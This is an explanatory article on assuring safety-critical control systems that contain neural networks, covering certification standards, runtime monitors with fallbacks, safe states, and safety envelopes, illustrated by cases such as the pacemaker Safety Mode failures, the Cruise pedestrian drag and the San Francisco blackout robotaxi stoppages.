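# Safe states and minimal trusted cores for control systems with learned components

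## Background: how safety-critical control is assured and what learning changes

A control system is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do other serious damage. Examples include flight controls, insulin pumps, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Engineers of such systems rely on two old design principles. The first is to define a safe state, in which the risk of harm is acceptable and can stay so, and a way to reach it when something goes wrong. For example, a train that loses contact with the signalling system brakes to a halt. The second is to put whatever must never fail into a trusted core, a part small enough for people to check completely. Both principles date from a time when people also wrote the rest of the system line by line and could explain each line. Today the main controller, or the part that interprets camera images, may be a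 neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody can fully verify a large neural network, so the question is whether a safe state and a trusted core can make up for that.

### The control loop

Systems of this kind are feedback loops with four parts. In a car's cruise control, the sensor measures the speed, the controller compares it with the speed the driver has set and computes a command, and the actuator, here the throttle, carries it out. The fourth part is the car itself, which engineers call the plant, their word for the physical thing under control. On a hill the car slows, the measured speed drops below the set speed, and the controller opens the throttle until the gap closes. Mathematically, the plant has a state *x* (here its speed), the controller chooses an input *u* based on *x*, and an equation d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*, *u*) describes how the state changes over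 time. Engineers know *F* quite accurately for many plants, which is why they can prove things about them.

A learned component can either replace the controller in this loop or sit between the sensor and the controller and interpret the sensor's output. More recent cruise controls, for example, also keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. They may use a neural network to find that vehicle in a camera image, because no one knows how to write a formula that turns pixels into "a car, 40 metres away". Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe a similar design for automated emergency braking. Learned perception builds a model of the surroundings, with the positions and movements of nearby cars and cyclists, then a planning stage picks a manoeuvre and an execution stage brakes. Errors in a loop also tend to compound, because a wrong command changes the state of the plant and therefore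 what the sensor measures next.

### How engineers assure conventional software

Assurance starts from the possible harm and works back to the code. IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, illustrates the procedure with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade (IEC, 2004). A hazard analysis establishes that once the cover is 5 mm open, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable this function has to be, given how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or the loss of a hand) and how often someone lifts the cover. The requirement applies to the whole chain, from the switch on the cover through the circuit to the motor and the brake.

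IEC 61508 grades dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 permits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level lowers both limits tenfold, so SIL 4 permits between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. In the IEC's example, the blade's interlock needs SIL 2.

Aviation has a similar scale. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, sets a permitted probability for each class of failure. The software standard DO-178C assigns the same classes a design assurance level, from E up to A, and tests must meet stricter criteria at higher levels.

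| Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Code coverage required of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | statements and decisions |
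| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | statements |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | order of 10⁻³ or less | D | none |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none |

The figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them. The resulting limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore applies to each failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is higher. Under a second rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure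 is.

Nobody can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for software, because a billion hours of running is about 114,000 years. Software also does not wear out at random as a valve does. It fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake it already contains. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and instead allows development assurance, a disciplined process whose rigour rises with the severity of the possible failure. Level A software therefore comes with a record of how people specified, built and checked it, rather than a demonstrated failure rate.

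That record depends on traceability. Developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, a principle that *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) puts at the centre of the DO-178 process. To measure structural coverage, testers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reached may do something that nobody asked for. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), writing about the previous edition of the standard in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that coverage is measured because tests based on requirements can show that software does what it should, but cannot by themselves show that it does nothing else.

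Suppose a program opens a relief valve if the pressure is high or if the operator presses a button. Statement coverage needs only a test in which the valve opens. Decision coverage also needs one in which it stays shut. Testers could produce both results by varying only the pressure, and a program that ignores the button would pass. Level A therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough here: high pressure alone, the button alone, and neither. In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne code with more than 36 conditions in one decision. At a hundred tests a second, trying every combination of 36 independent inputs would take almost 22 years.

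### What changes with a neural network

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The program that does this is a short set of loops, which engineers can write and review like any other code. But the network's behavior depends almost entirely on the weights, often millions of them, which a training algorithm has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples.

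Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map the value of a weight to a particular function of a neural network, so an auditor cannot trace a given weight to the requirement it serves. Declaring the weights to be a configuration file does not help, because DO-178C allows such files only if developers verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Developers can do that for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge that they cannot for a large network.

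Coverage has the opposite problem of being far too easy to achieve. A test of ordinary control code explores some branches and misses others, but a network's code has hardly any branches, so every input runs through nearly all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. Two networks with the same layers can run on identical code, so the same test would give both full coverage even if one were well trained to steer an aircraft along a taxiway and the other were filled with random weights.

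Learning also changes the specification. A requirement such as "stop the blade within one second" exists before the code and independently of it. Nobody can specify "recognise a cyclist" as exactly, so the training examples have to serve as the specification. Rueß and Burton treat the training data as specifying both the situations in which the component will operate and the outputs it should produce there, and the data may be incomplete or wrong on either count. If the data include no cyclists at dusk, the specification and the network share that gap, and comparing them will not reveal it. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) says that assurance includes showing that there are no surprises, and that nothing in a learned component's source code traces to design intent.

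How much this matters depends on the level. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements, which are the detailed requirements from which programmers write code. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network that stops learning before it enters service can meet every level D objective. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to level C by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirement. Code that faithfully reproduces the network's arithmetic satisfies this requirement whatever the network does, so assurance depends almost entirely on testing the network against the broader requirements above it. *Runway Sign Classifier* also leaves structural coverage of the network's code out of scope, on the grounds that it is unrepresentative. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the standard methods are insufficient above level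 C, the levels at which a failure can kill.

### The transfer argument

If engineers cannot assure the network, assuring what surrounds it may be enough. They already protect systems against controllers they cannot verify, including human operators. A runtime monitor observes the plant, and when safety requires it, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup controller, which carries out a fallback mode such as braking. The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this type. The case for protecting a system with a learned component in the same way rests on four premises, which the distance-keeping cruise control can illustrate.

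1. Engineers can describe the harms as states of the plant to stay out of. For the car, these are the states in which its distance to the vehicle ahead is zero.
2. From every state in which the system may call on the fallback, the fallback prevents those harms. Full braking has to be enough at any distance and speed where the system still counts on it.
3. The monitor detects in time that the plant needs the fallback. It must know the distance and the speeds accurately enough, and early enough, for braking still to work.
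4. Engineers can assure the monitor, the switch and the fallback, nothing can bypass them, and they do not fail together with the learned component. A monitor that takes its distance from the same network as the controller violates this, since one overlooked car defeats both.

The conclusion is that the learned component needs no safety assurance of its own.

Let *H* be the set of harmful states and *E* the safety envelope, the set of states from which the fallback keeps the plant out of *H* from then on. The two sets cannot overlap, because the fallback cannot keep a plant out of *H* if it is already there. Suppose the plant starts in *E*. If the learned controller keeps it there, it never enters *H*. If the controller steers it towards the edge of *E*, the monitor switches to the fallback while the plant is still inside, and the fallback keeps it out of *H*. The plant therefore stays out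 of *H* whatever commands the learned controller issues.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) state in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that an assured mechanism of this sort guarantees safety regardless of the primary controller. Developers can also change that controller without repeating the safety verification. This would be very useful for learned components, since a manufacturer could retrain its network every month and keep the same safety evidence.

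The logic is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises. Hobbs and colleagues stop short of the full conclusion. They intend the method to raise confidence in safety, not to replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. There is good reason for that reservation, because their guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the plant and no longer hold when the real plant differs significantly from it. The fallback can also fail in practice, and a network that triggers it every hour runs that risk far more often than one that triggers it once a year. Cofer also questions the fourth premise, asking whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For example, a monitor that has to recognise cyclists must perform the same task that engineers needed a network for.

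When conventional methods cannot assure a component, engineers and regulators can respond in three ways, alone or in combination. They can contain it, which puts the transfer argument into practice. They can assure the learned component itself, using evidence about its data, its training and the finished model instead of traceable code. European aviation guidance calls this learning assurance. Or they can keep it out of critical functions. Europe's aviation regulator does this for now at levels A and B, and some safety standards forbid certain uses outright, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

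## Safe states and fallback modes

Premise 2 of the transfer argument requires the fallback to prevent harm from every state in which the system may switch to it. This is easier for a train, which can brake to a halt on a protected track and stand there for hours, than for plants that have no such safe state. A car can always stop, but on some roads stopping may be deadly.

### Three definitions

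IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the vocabulary part of IEC 61508, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, and the equipment under control is the plant, such as a press or chemical reactor, rather than the computer attached to it. A reactor that is still heating up is therefore not in a safe state, even if its controller has shut down without error. A note adds that some safe states require continued control of the plant, either briefly or indefinitely.

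ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state more narrowly, as an operating mode of an "item", such as the steering system, that carries no unreasonable risk after a failure. Possible modes include "system off" and "degraded operation". *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares this definition with competing definitions. Engineers cannot judge whether a mode is safe by looking at the item alone. For example, switching off a parking assistant is harmless, but switching off electronic steering on a motorway is dangerous.

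The restriction to failures is more of a problem for learned components. A network that does not detect a cyclist may be running on sound hardware and correct code, so nothing has failed in the usual sense, yet the situation is dangerous. Stolte and colleagues drop the restriction and define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, whether or not there is a fault.

The automated-driving industry mostly uses the term "minimal risk condition". It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by the engineering society SAE International that is better known as J3016. J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request, while at Level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

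| Term | What it describes | Test of risk | Must the plant stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state, IEC 61508 | the plant | no unacceptable risk | no, it may need continuous control |
| Safe state, ISO 26262 | a system in the vehicle, after a failure | no unreasonable risk | no, degraded operation may qualify |
| Minimal risk condition, SAE J3016 | the vehicle, when a trip cannot or should not continue | reduces the risk of a crash | yes |

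J3016 sets no risk threshold, so a car that stops in the fast lane in fog may have reached a minimal risk condition even though few people would call its risk acceptable. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition need not be a safe state. They also found that a draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, equated the two terms, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them.

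Bryant Walker Smith (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022) considers a car that stops in a live traffic lane. If its driveshaft has broken in heavy traffic, no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer has destroyed its sensors, stopping there may be the best the automated system can do, but the car could still have reached the shoulder. Smith would therefore separate the attainable condition, which depends on what the automation can still do, from the expected condition, which depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle. Without this distinction, the definition of a minimal risk condition becomes circular, because a system that can only stop in its lane would always reach its own minimal risk condition, and any system that reliably stops would count as Level 4.

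### The state, the mode and the manoeuvre

A safe state is a condition of the plant, and a fallback mode is a behaviour of the control system. Reaching the safe state after a fault usually takes a manoeuvre, which can itself go wrong. For a car with a failing sensor, the safe state might be a standstill on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. The fallback mode includes the lane change and braking that get the car there, and whatever holds it there afterwards.

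ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes the minimal risk manoeuvre, which the automated system performs, from the minimal risk condition it is meant to reach. Its two simplest manoeuvres are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. But *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre even if it ends in a minimal risk condition, since any other manoeuvre may end in one too.

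A fallback that takes account of the surroundings needs perception, which may be the component in doubt. A fallback without perception avoids that dependence but does the same thing everywhere. J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the extreme case in which the vehicle comes to a controlled stop in its path after an event has disabled the whole automated driving system.

The right fallback manoeuvre depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A highway car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might halt at once. Under the draft UN guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come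 to a full stop with the parking brake on, but the guidance does not specify how to get there.

### Fail-safe, fail-passive and fail-operational

Engineers also classify systems by what they still do after a fault. Stolte and colleagues make the classes exact. For a combination of faults *f*, they set *o*(*f*) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer performs it, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the available performance *p*ₐ(*f*) with the nominal performance *p*ₙ:

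- Fail-operational: *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙ. The system carries on at full performance.
- Fail-degraded: *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙ. An example is an engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly.
- Fail-safe: *o*(*f*) = 0. The system gives up its function and goes to a defined condition that is safe.
- Fail-unsafe: *o*(*f*) = −1.

A design's class depends on which combination of faults is considered. A design may be fail-safe for any one fault but fail-unsafe for some pair of faults. The class also depends on where the engineer draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe electronic steering in which two motors move the same steering rack. If a fault leaves one motor turning freely without producing torque, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full torque, and fail-degraded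 if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely.

The term "fail-passive" comes from automatic landing. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2022), requires a fail-passive landing system to detect and neutralise any failure that is not extremely remote before it significantly affects the aircraft's trim, flight path or attitude. The system does not then complete the landing, so a pilot has to take over. The pilot must decide at the decision height whether to continue, and EASA allows automatic landing control to be lost below that height in at most one in a thousand approaches. A fail-operational system still completes the landing automatically if a failure occurs below a specified height. A fail-passive system leaves the plant undisturbed, but this does not make it fail-safe, because an aircraft 30 metres above the ground cannot stay in that state for long.

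IEC deliberately left the concept of "fail safe" out of IEC 61508. It says the concept may be useful where failure modes are well defined and complexity is relatively low, but the standard also has to cover far more complex systems. Large neural networks are complex, and their failure modes are not well defined.

### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

Removing energy from a press or a conveyor belt usually removes the danger. Motor drives have a standard function for this, listed by Schneider Electric as "safe torque off", which prevents the motor from producing force. Similarly, air pressure can hold a train's brakes off, so that they engage if a hose bursts. These fallbacks need no computer and hardly any information about the situation.

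An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Its safe state is controlled flight, which can last only as long as the fuel and must end in a landing. A patient whose heart does not beat adequately on its own can go without a pacemaker for only a few seconds, and an automated insulin pump that stops using its glucose sensor's readings still has to deliver insulin at some rate. The note in IEC 61508 about continuous control applies to these plants. Their fallback is itself a controller, with sensors and settings that can be wrong. This makes premise 4 harder to meet, because engineers must assure a part that does a simplified version of the main controller's job.

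### A backup that stops pacing

A pacemaker senses the heart's electrical activity through a wire and sends a pulse when a beat is overdue. Boston Scientific (2026) equips its pacemakers with a Safety Mode in case the processor, program code or memory fails. The mode runs on dedicated hardware that is minimal and independent of the parts it replaces. Three resets within about 48 hours trigger Safety Mode. The device never returns to normal operation, so the company recommends replacing it.

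The device uses fixed settings to pace the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. It delivers 72.5 pulses a minute, each at 5 volts instead of the usual 3.5 and lasting 1 millisecond instead of the usual 0.4.

The danger lies in how the device senses heartbeats. In ordinary pacing, the smallest signal it can register as a heartbeat is normally 2.5 millivolts, whereas in Safety Mode it is 0.25 millivolts. Safety Mode also uses unipolar sensing, which measures the voltage between the tip of the lead in the heart and the metal case of the device in the chest. Bipolar sensing measures between two contacts on the lead, but some patients' leads have only one, and the backup has to work with all of them. The unipolar circuit also picks up electrical signals from nearby muscles, which the device may mistake for heartbeats when the patient moves an arm.

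Each muscle signal that the pacemaker registers as a heartbeat restarts the wait for the next pulse, about 0.83 seconds at 72.5 pulses a minute. If muscle signals keep arriving at shorter intervals, the device sends no pulse. A patient whose own heartbeat is adequate may notice little, but one who depends on the pacemaker may faint or die. Clinicians can normally hold a magnet over a pacemaker to make it pace regardless of what it senses, but Safety Mode disables this response too.

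Most of these devices entered Safety Mode because of battery problems, not the processor faults the company designed it for. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023), the battery's internal impedance rises late in the life of some models. Communicating with a clinic's equipment then draws enough power that the voltage drops and the device resets. In the models covered by the advisory, the problem occurs in 8 per cent of devices by nine years and 49 per cent by eleven. The society lists 15 reports of pauses during such communication, some lasting about 20 seconds, and three deaths of pacemaker-dependent patients that might not have occurred if doctors had replaced the devices as the company had recommended.

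*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) compared Safety Mode with the backup modes of two competitors, Abbott and Medtronic. The researchers searched the US regulator's database of device problems for reports from 2014 to 2024 and found 648 major adverse events, such as cardiac arrest, fainting and falls. Safety Mode accounted for 537 of them, Abbott's mode for 80 and Medtronic's for 31.

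These counts do not show how dangerous each mode is per patient, because doctors and patients report to the database voluntarily, publicity about a recall can prompt more reports, and the comparison does not include the number of devices that entered each mode. The descriptions of the events are better evidence. Of the 354 reports of fainting in Safety Mode, 204 mentioned inhibited pacing or false sensing, compared with none of the 71 reports of fainting in the other two modes. At the same rate, about 41 of those 71 would have mentioned it. Reporters who had read the company's warnings may have been more likely to look for inhibition, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

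The problem later affected the company's Accolade family. By 18 March 2026, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. An update in August 2025 was meant to keep devices out of Safety Mode by switching off their wireless link once the battery's impedance reached a threshold. It sometimes switched the link off when a magnet had distorted the impedance test, and sometimes didn't switch it off completely, so the company released another update in March 2026. The updates make devices less likely to enter Safety Mode, but the mode still has the fixed settings that can inhibit pacing.

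These pacemakers contain no learned component, so they are a clean test of premise 2. Safety Mode has much of what engineers want from a trusted core. It is small, separate from the main processor and impossible to reprogram by accident. Yet it can work exactly as specified and still let a pacemaker-dependent patient's heart stop. Such a patient can be outside the transfer argument's safety envelope *E* as soon as the fallback starts, whether the main program is conventional code or a neural network.

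### When pulling over does the harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right, but still hit her before it stopped. It then moved again to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology, the software had not detected that she was under the car.

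Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the car chose this response. After a collision, one subsystem determined whether the car should pull over or remain stopped, based on the road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this impact as a lateral collision and commanded the car to pull over.

After most minor collisions, a car is safer at the side of the road than in a traffic lane, and Smith's expected condition would be a stop at the roadside. Here the initial stop was much safer, and the attempt to improve on it caused the further harm. The safety of the manoeuvre depended on a fact that the system had got wrong. When a system has several fallbacks, Premise 2 therefore holds only if the system also chooses the right one, and that choice can depend on perception.

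Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem, since by Cruise's estimate a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur in this way once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company changed its software so that the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, suggests the more general precaution of waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This does not require the car to classify the impact correctly, but the car must recognise that it has hit a person, and somebody must answer its request.

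### When a whole fleet stops

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and most of the time this worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

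Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation of its decision from a remote employee before it crosses. The employee advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. On the night of the blackout, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the street for an answer.

Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) quotes San Francisco's mayor, who had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and asked Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

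Such a system can work for years and then fail in an hour. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars asks for advice once an hour and each answer takes one minute. On average about 17 employees are busy, so a staff of 20 or so can handle ordinary traffic. If a blackout makes every car ask ten times an hour, 167 requests arrive each minute and 20 employees can answer only an eighth of them. The average request rate on ordinary days is a poor guide to this risk, because a blackout causes many cars to ask at the same time.

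Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, but experts whom Axios consulted suspected the loss of mobile phone service. Either way, the fallback depended on something that the blackout could overload or disable. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed operational management, saying the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service sooner.

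Each stop was cautious on its own. A single stationary car with flashing lights is a small hazard that other drivers can get around, but hundreds of them can block a fire engine's route. An analysis of one vehicle's safe state would miss this harm, because the relevant plant is the street network with all the cars in it.

### Handing control to a human

Many systems have no automatic fallback for some situations and hand control to a person instead. A handover does not put the plant in a safe state. When a driver takes over a car, for example, it is still travelling at the same speed towards the same obstacle. Premise 2 then depends on whether the person can understand the situation and act in the time that remains.

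J3016 makes the driver the fallback at Level 3. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after alerting the driver to take over. Before the alert, the driver need not monitor the road but has to be receptive to an alarm. In a driving-simulator experiment without emergencies, Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 170 metres in five seconds and almost 900 metres in 26 seconds. The system also needs a fallback for when the driver does not respond, and some cars then brake to a halt in their lane.

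A person who takes over the controls must also understand the situation and respond correctly. On 1 June 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without their normal protection against stalling. The aircraft was still in level flight, and holding its usual pitch and engine power would have kept it there. Instead, one pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The speed readings were valid again after about a minute, but the crew did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

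The pilots took the controls within seconds and had minutes to recover, so a short reaction time would not have been enough evidence that the handover was safe. The automation had also handed over control when its instruments were unreliable, which made the situation harder for the pilots too. A learned controller that hands over control whenever it receives an unfamiliar input would likewise tend to do so at the hardest moments for its human backup.

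Remote operators have a similar problem. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026) in *Automated vehicles*, when a car has stopped itself, the operator must understand the situation inside and around it, check that the cause of the stop has gone, and plan a way back into traffic. The operator may be looking after several cars, and may have had little to do for hours before the call. Most of the information comes from the stranded car's own sensors, so if these caused the stop, the operator's information is worse too. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely under these conditions, but expect experience to reduce them.

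### What a fallback must satisfy

Premise 2 can now be split into five conditions, each of which engineers have to check separately.

1. **Safe in context.** The fallback has to be safe for this patient or on this stretch of road. A fixed fallback can meet this condition only if its designers exclude the patients and places for which it is unsafe.
2. **Reachable.** The plant has to get to the safe state with the time, energy, sensors and actuators that remain after the fault. J3016 gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition.
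3. **Sustainable for long enough.** The safe state has to last until help arrives or the plant can leave it safely. Kröger and Brettin warn that even a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as the traffic changes. A pacemaker in Safety Mode must last until surgery, but the Heart Rhythm Society notes that earlier estimates of its remaining battery life no longer hold if high impedance triggered the mode.
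4. **Safe in numbers.** If one event can send many units into the fallback together, the designers have to assess them together. Kröger and Brettin, who otherwise deal with private cars, add that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles of a fleet.
5. **Reversible where entry may be mistaken.** A monitor that can raise a false alarm needs a way back to normal operation, or each false alarm becomes a lasting loss.

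The conditions can conflict. A permanent fallback protects against a faulty processor that might wrongly report itself healthy, but it makes a battery problem irreversible. A car that is allowed to leave its safe state on its own can clear the road sooner, but it can drag a pedestrian. European rules deal with this by letting a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that neither these rules nor the standards specify in detail how the car should then rejoin traffic, or what to do if the cause remains.

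In the worst case, the operator must either leave the car in an unacceptable position or take an unacceptable risk by moving it. By then it is too late for a better fallback, so Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the operating domain in advance to exclude roads where the car's fallback might end in an unacceptable position. For example, a long bridge without a shoulder could be excluded because it has no safe place to stop, even if the network could drive across it perfectly well.

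## Safety envelopes

Even a good fallback prevents harm only if it starts in time. A car with perfect brakes still hits an obstacle if it brakes too late. The safety envelope marks the last states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. To compute it, engineers need a description of the harm and a model of how the plant moves, and an error in either can void the guarantee without any sign of a fault.

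### States that are harmless so far

A car is approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road. Its state consists of its distance *d* to the obstacle and its speed *v*. At *d* = 20 m and *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car has not hit anything. But if its brakes can decelerate it by at most *b* = 6 m/s², it needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 33.3 m to stop. Unless it can swerve, it will hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

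Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is not harmful now, from the safe sets inside it, which the plant never has to leave. The largest safe set is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which the actuators can keep the plant out of harm for ever. For a car that can only brake, the kernel contains the states in which *d* is at least *v*²/(2*b*).

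The viability kernel is the largest envelope that any design could have. A particular fallback may have a smaller one, because it works from fewer states. If the car could also swerve, for example, the kernel would include states that are too close for braking, but a system whose only fallback is braking could not use them. A real system also takes some time *T* to react, and the car covers a distance *vT* before it slows down. The envelope for the example is therefore

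*h* = *d* − *vT* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0.

With *v* = 20 m/s, *T* = 0.5 s and *b* = 6 m/s², the boundary lies 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m from the obstacle. On a wet road with *b* = 3 m/s², it lies 76.7 m away.

If the road is wet but the software still uses *b* = 6, *h* stays positive until the car is 43.3 m from the obstacle. If the brakes respond half a second later, the car hits the obstacle at about 51 km/h, even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all work as specified. The only error is in the value of *b*, and it cannot be detected from the formula for *h*.

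### Computing an envelope

School physics is enough for the car, but most plants have no such formula. The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the harm. Engineers choose a margin function ℓ(*x*) that is negative exactly in the harmful states. For the car, the distance *d* will do. They then compute a value *V*(*x*), the smallest margin the plant will ever have if it starts in *x* and the control is the best possible. In discrete time steps, *V* satisfies

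*V*(*x*) = min { ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) },

where *f*(*x*, *u*) is the next state. In words, the value of a state is its own margin or the value of the best state it can reach next, whichever is smaller. A computer starts with *V* = ℓ on a grid of states and repeats the update. After one pass, *V* is also negative in states from which harm is unavoidable in one step, after two passes in states from which it is unavoidable in two, and so on. The states where *V* never becomes negative form the viability kernel. The calculation also yields a fallback, because the maximising *u* is the best control in each state.

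The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car, which has two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, a plant with five needs ten billion, and a drone in free flight, which has twelve, needs 10²⁴. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, describes this growth as the main obstacle to applying it directly. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five state variables.

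Lyapunov functions provide envelopes with less computation. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that a given controller always reduces, as friction reduces the energy of a pendulum. Because the quantity never rises, the plant cannot leave a region where the quantity is below a fixed value. Any such region without harmful states is an envelope, but it is often much smaller than the viability kernel. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the position and speed of a mass must both stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration is limited to the same range. The resulting envelope is an ellipse that covers about three quarters of the kernel's area. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup controllers for guaranteeing safety only in small regions. Their method searches for the largest region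 from which the plant also recovers by a deadline, but it relies on a linear approximation of the plant around one operating point.

Engineers can also have the system simulate its fallback from the current state during operation, instead of computing the whole set. The system checks that the simulated plant avoids harm and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill or, for an aircraft, a holding circle. This scales to complicated plants, but the prediction becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes.

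### From an envelope to a safety filter

The simplest way to use an envelope is to switch to the fallback at its edge. A safety filter instead corrects the learned controller's command a little at a time. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the standard way to build such a filter, with automotive uses in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

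To keep the plant inside the envelope, it is enough that *h* does not fall when it is zero. This condition is impractical by itself because it applies only exactly on the boundary, and a digital controller acts in steps. A control barrier function therefore has to satisfy a condition everywhere in the envelope, in its simplest form

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a h*,

where *a* is a positive constant. Far from the edge *h* may fall quickly, and near the edge only slowly. If *h* falls as fast as the condition permits, it decays as e^(−*at*) and never becomes negative.

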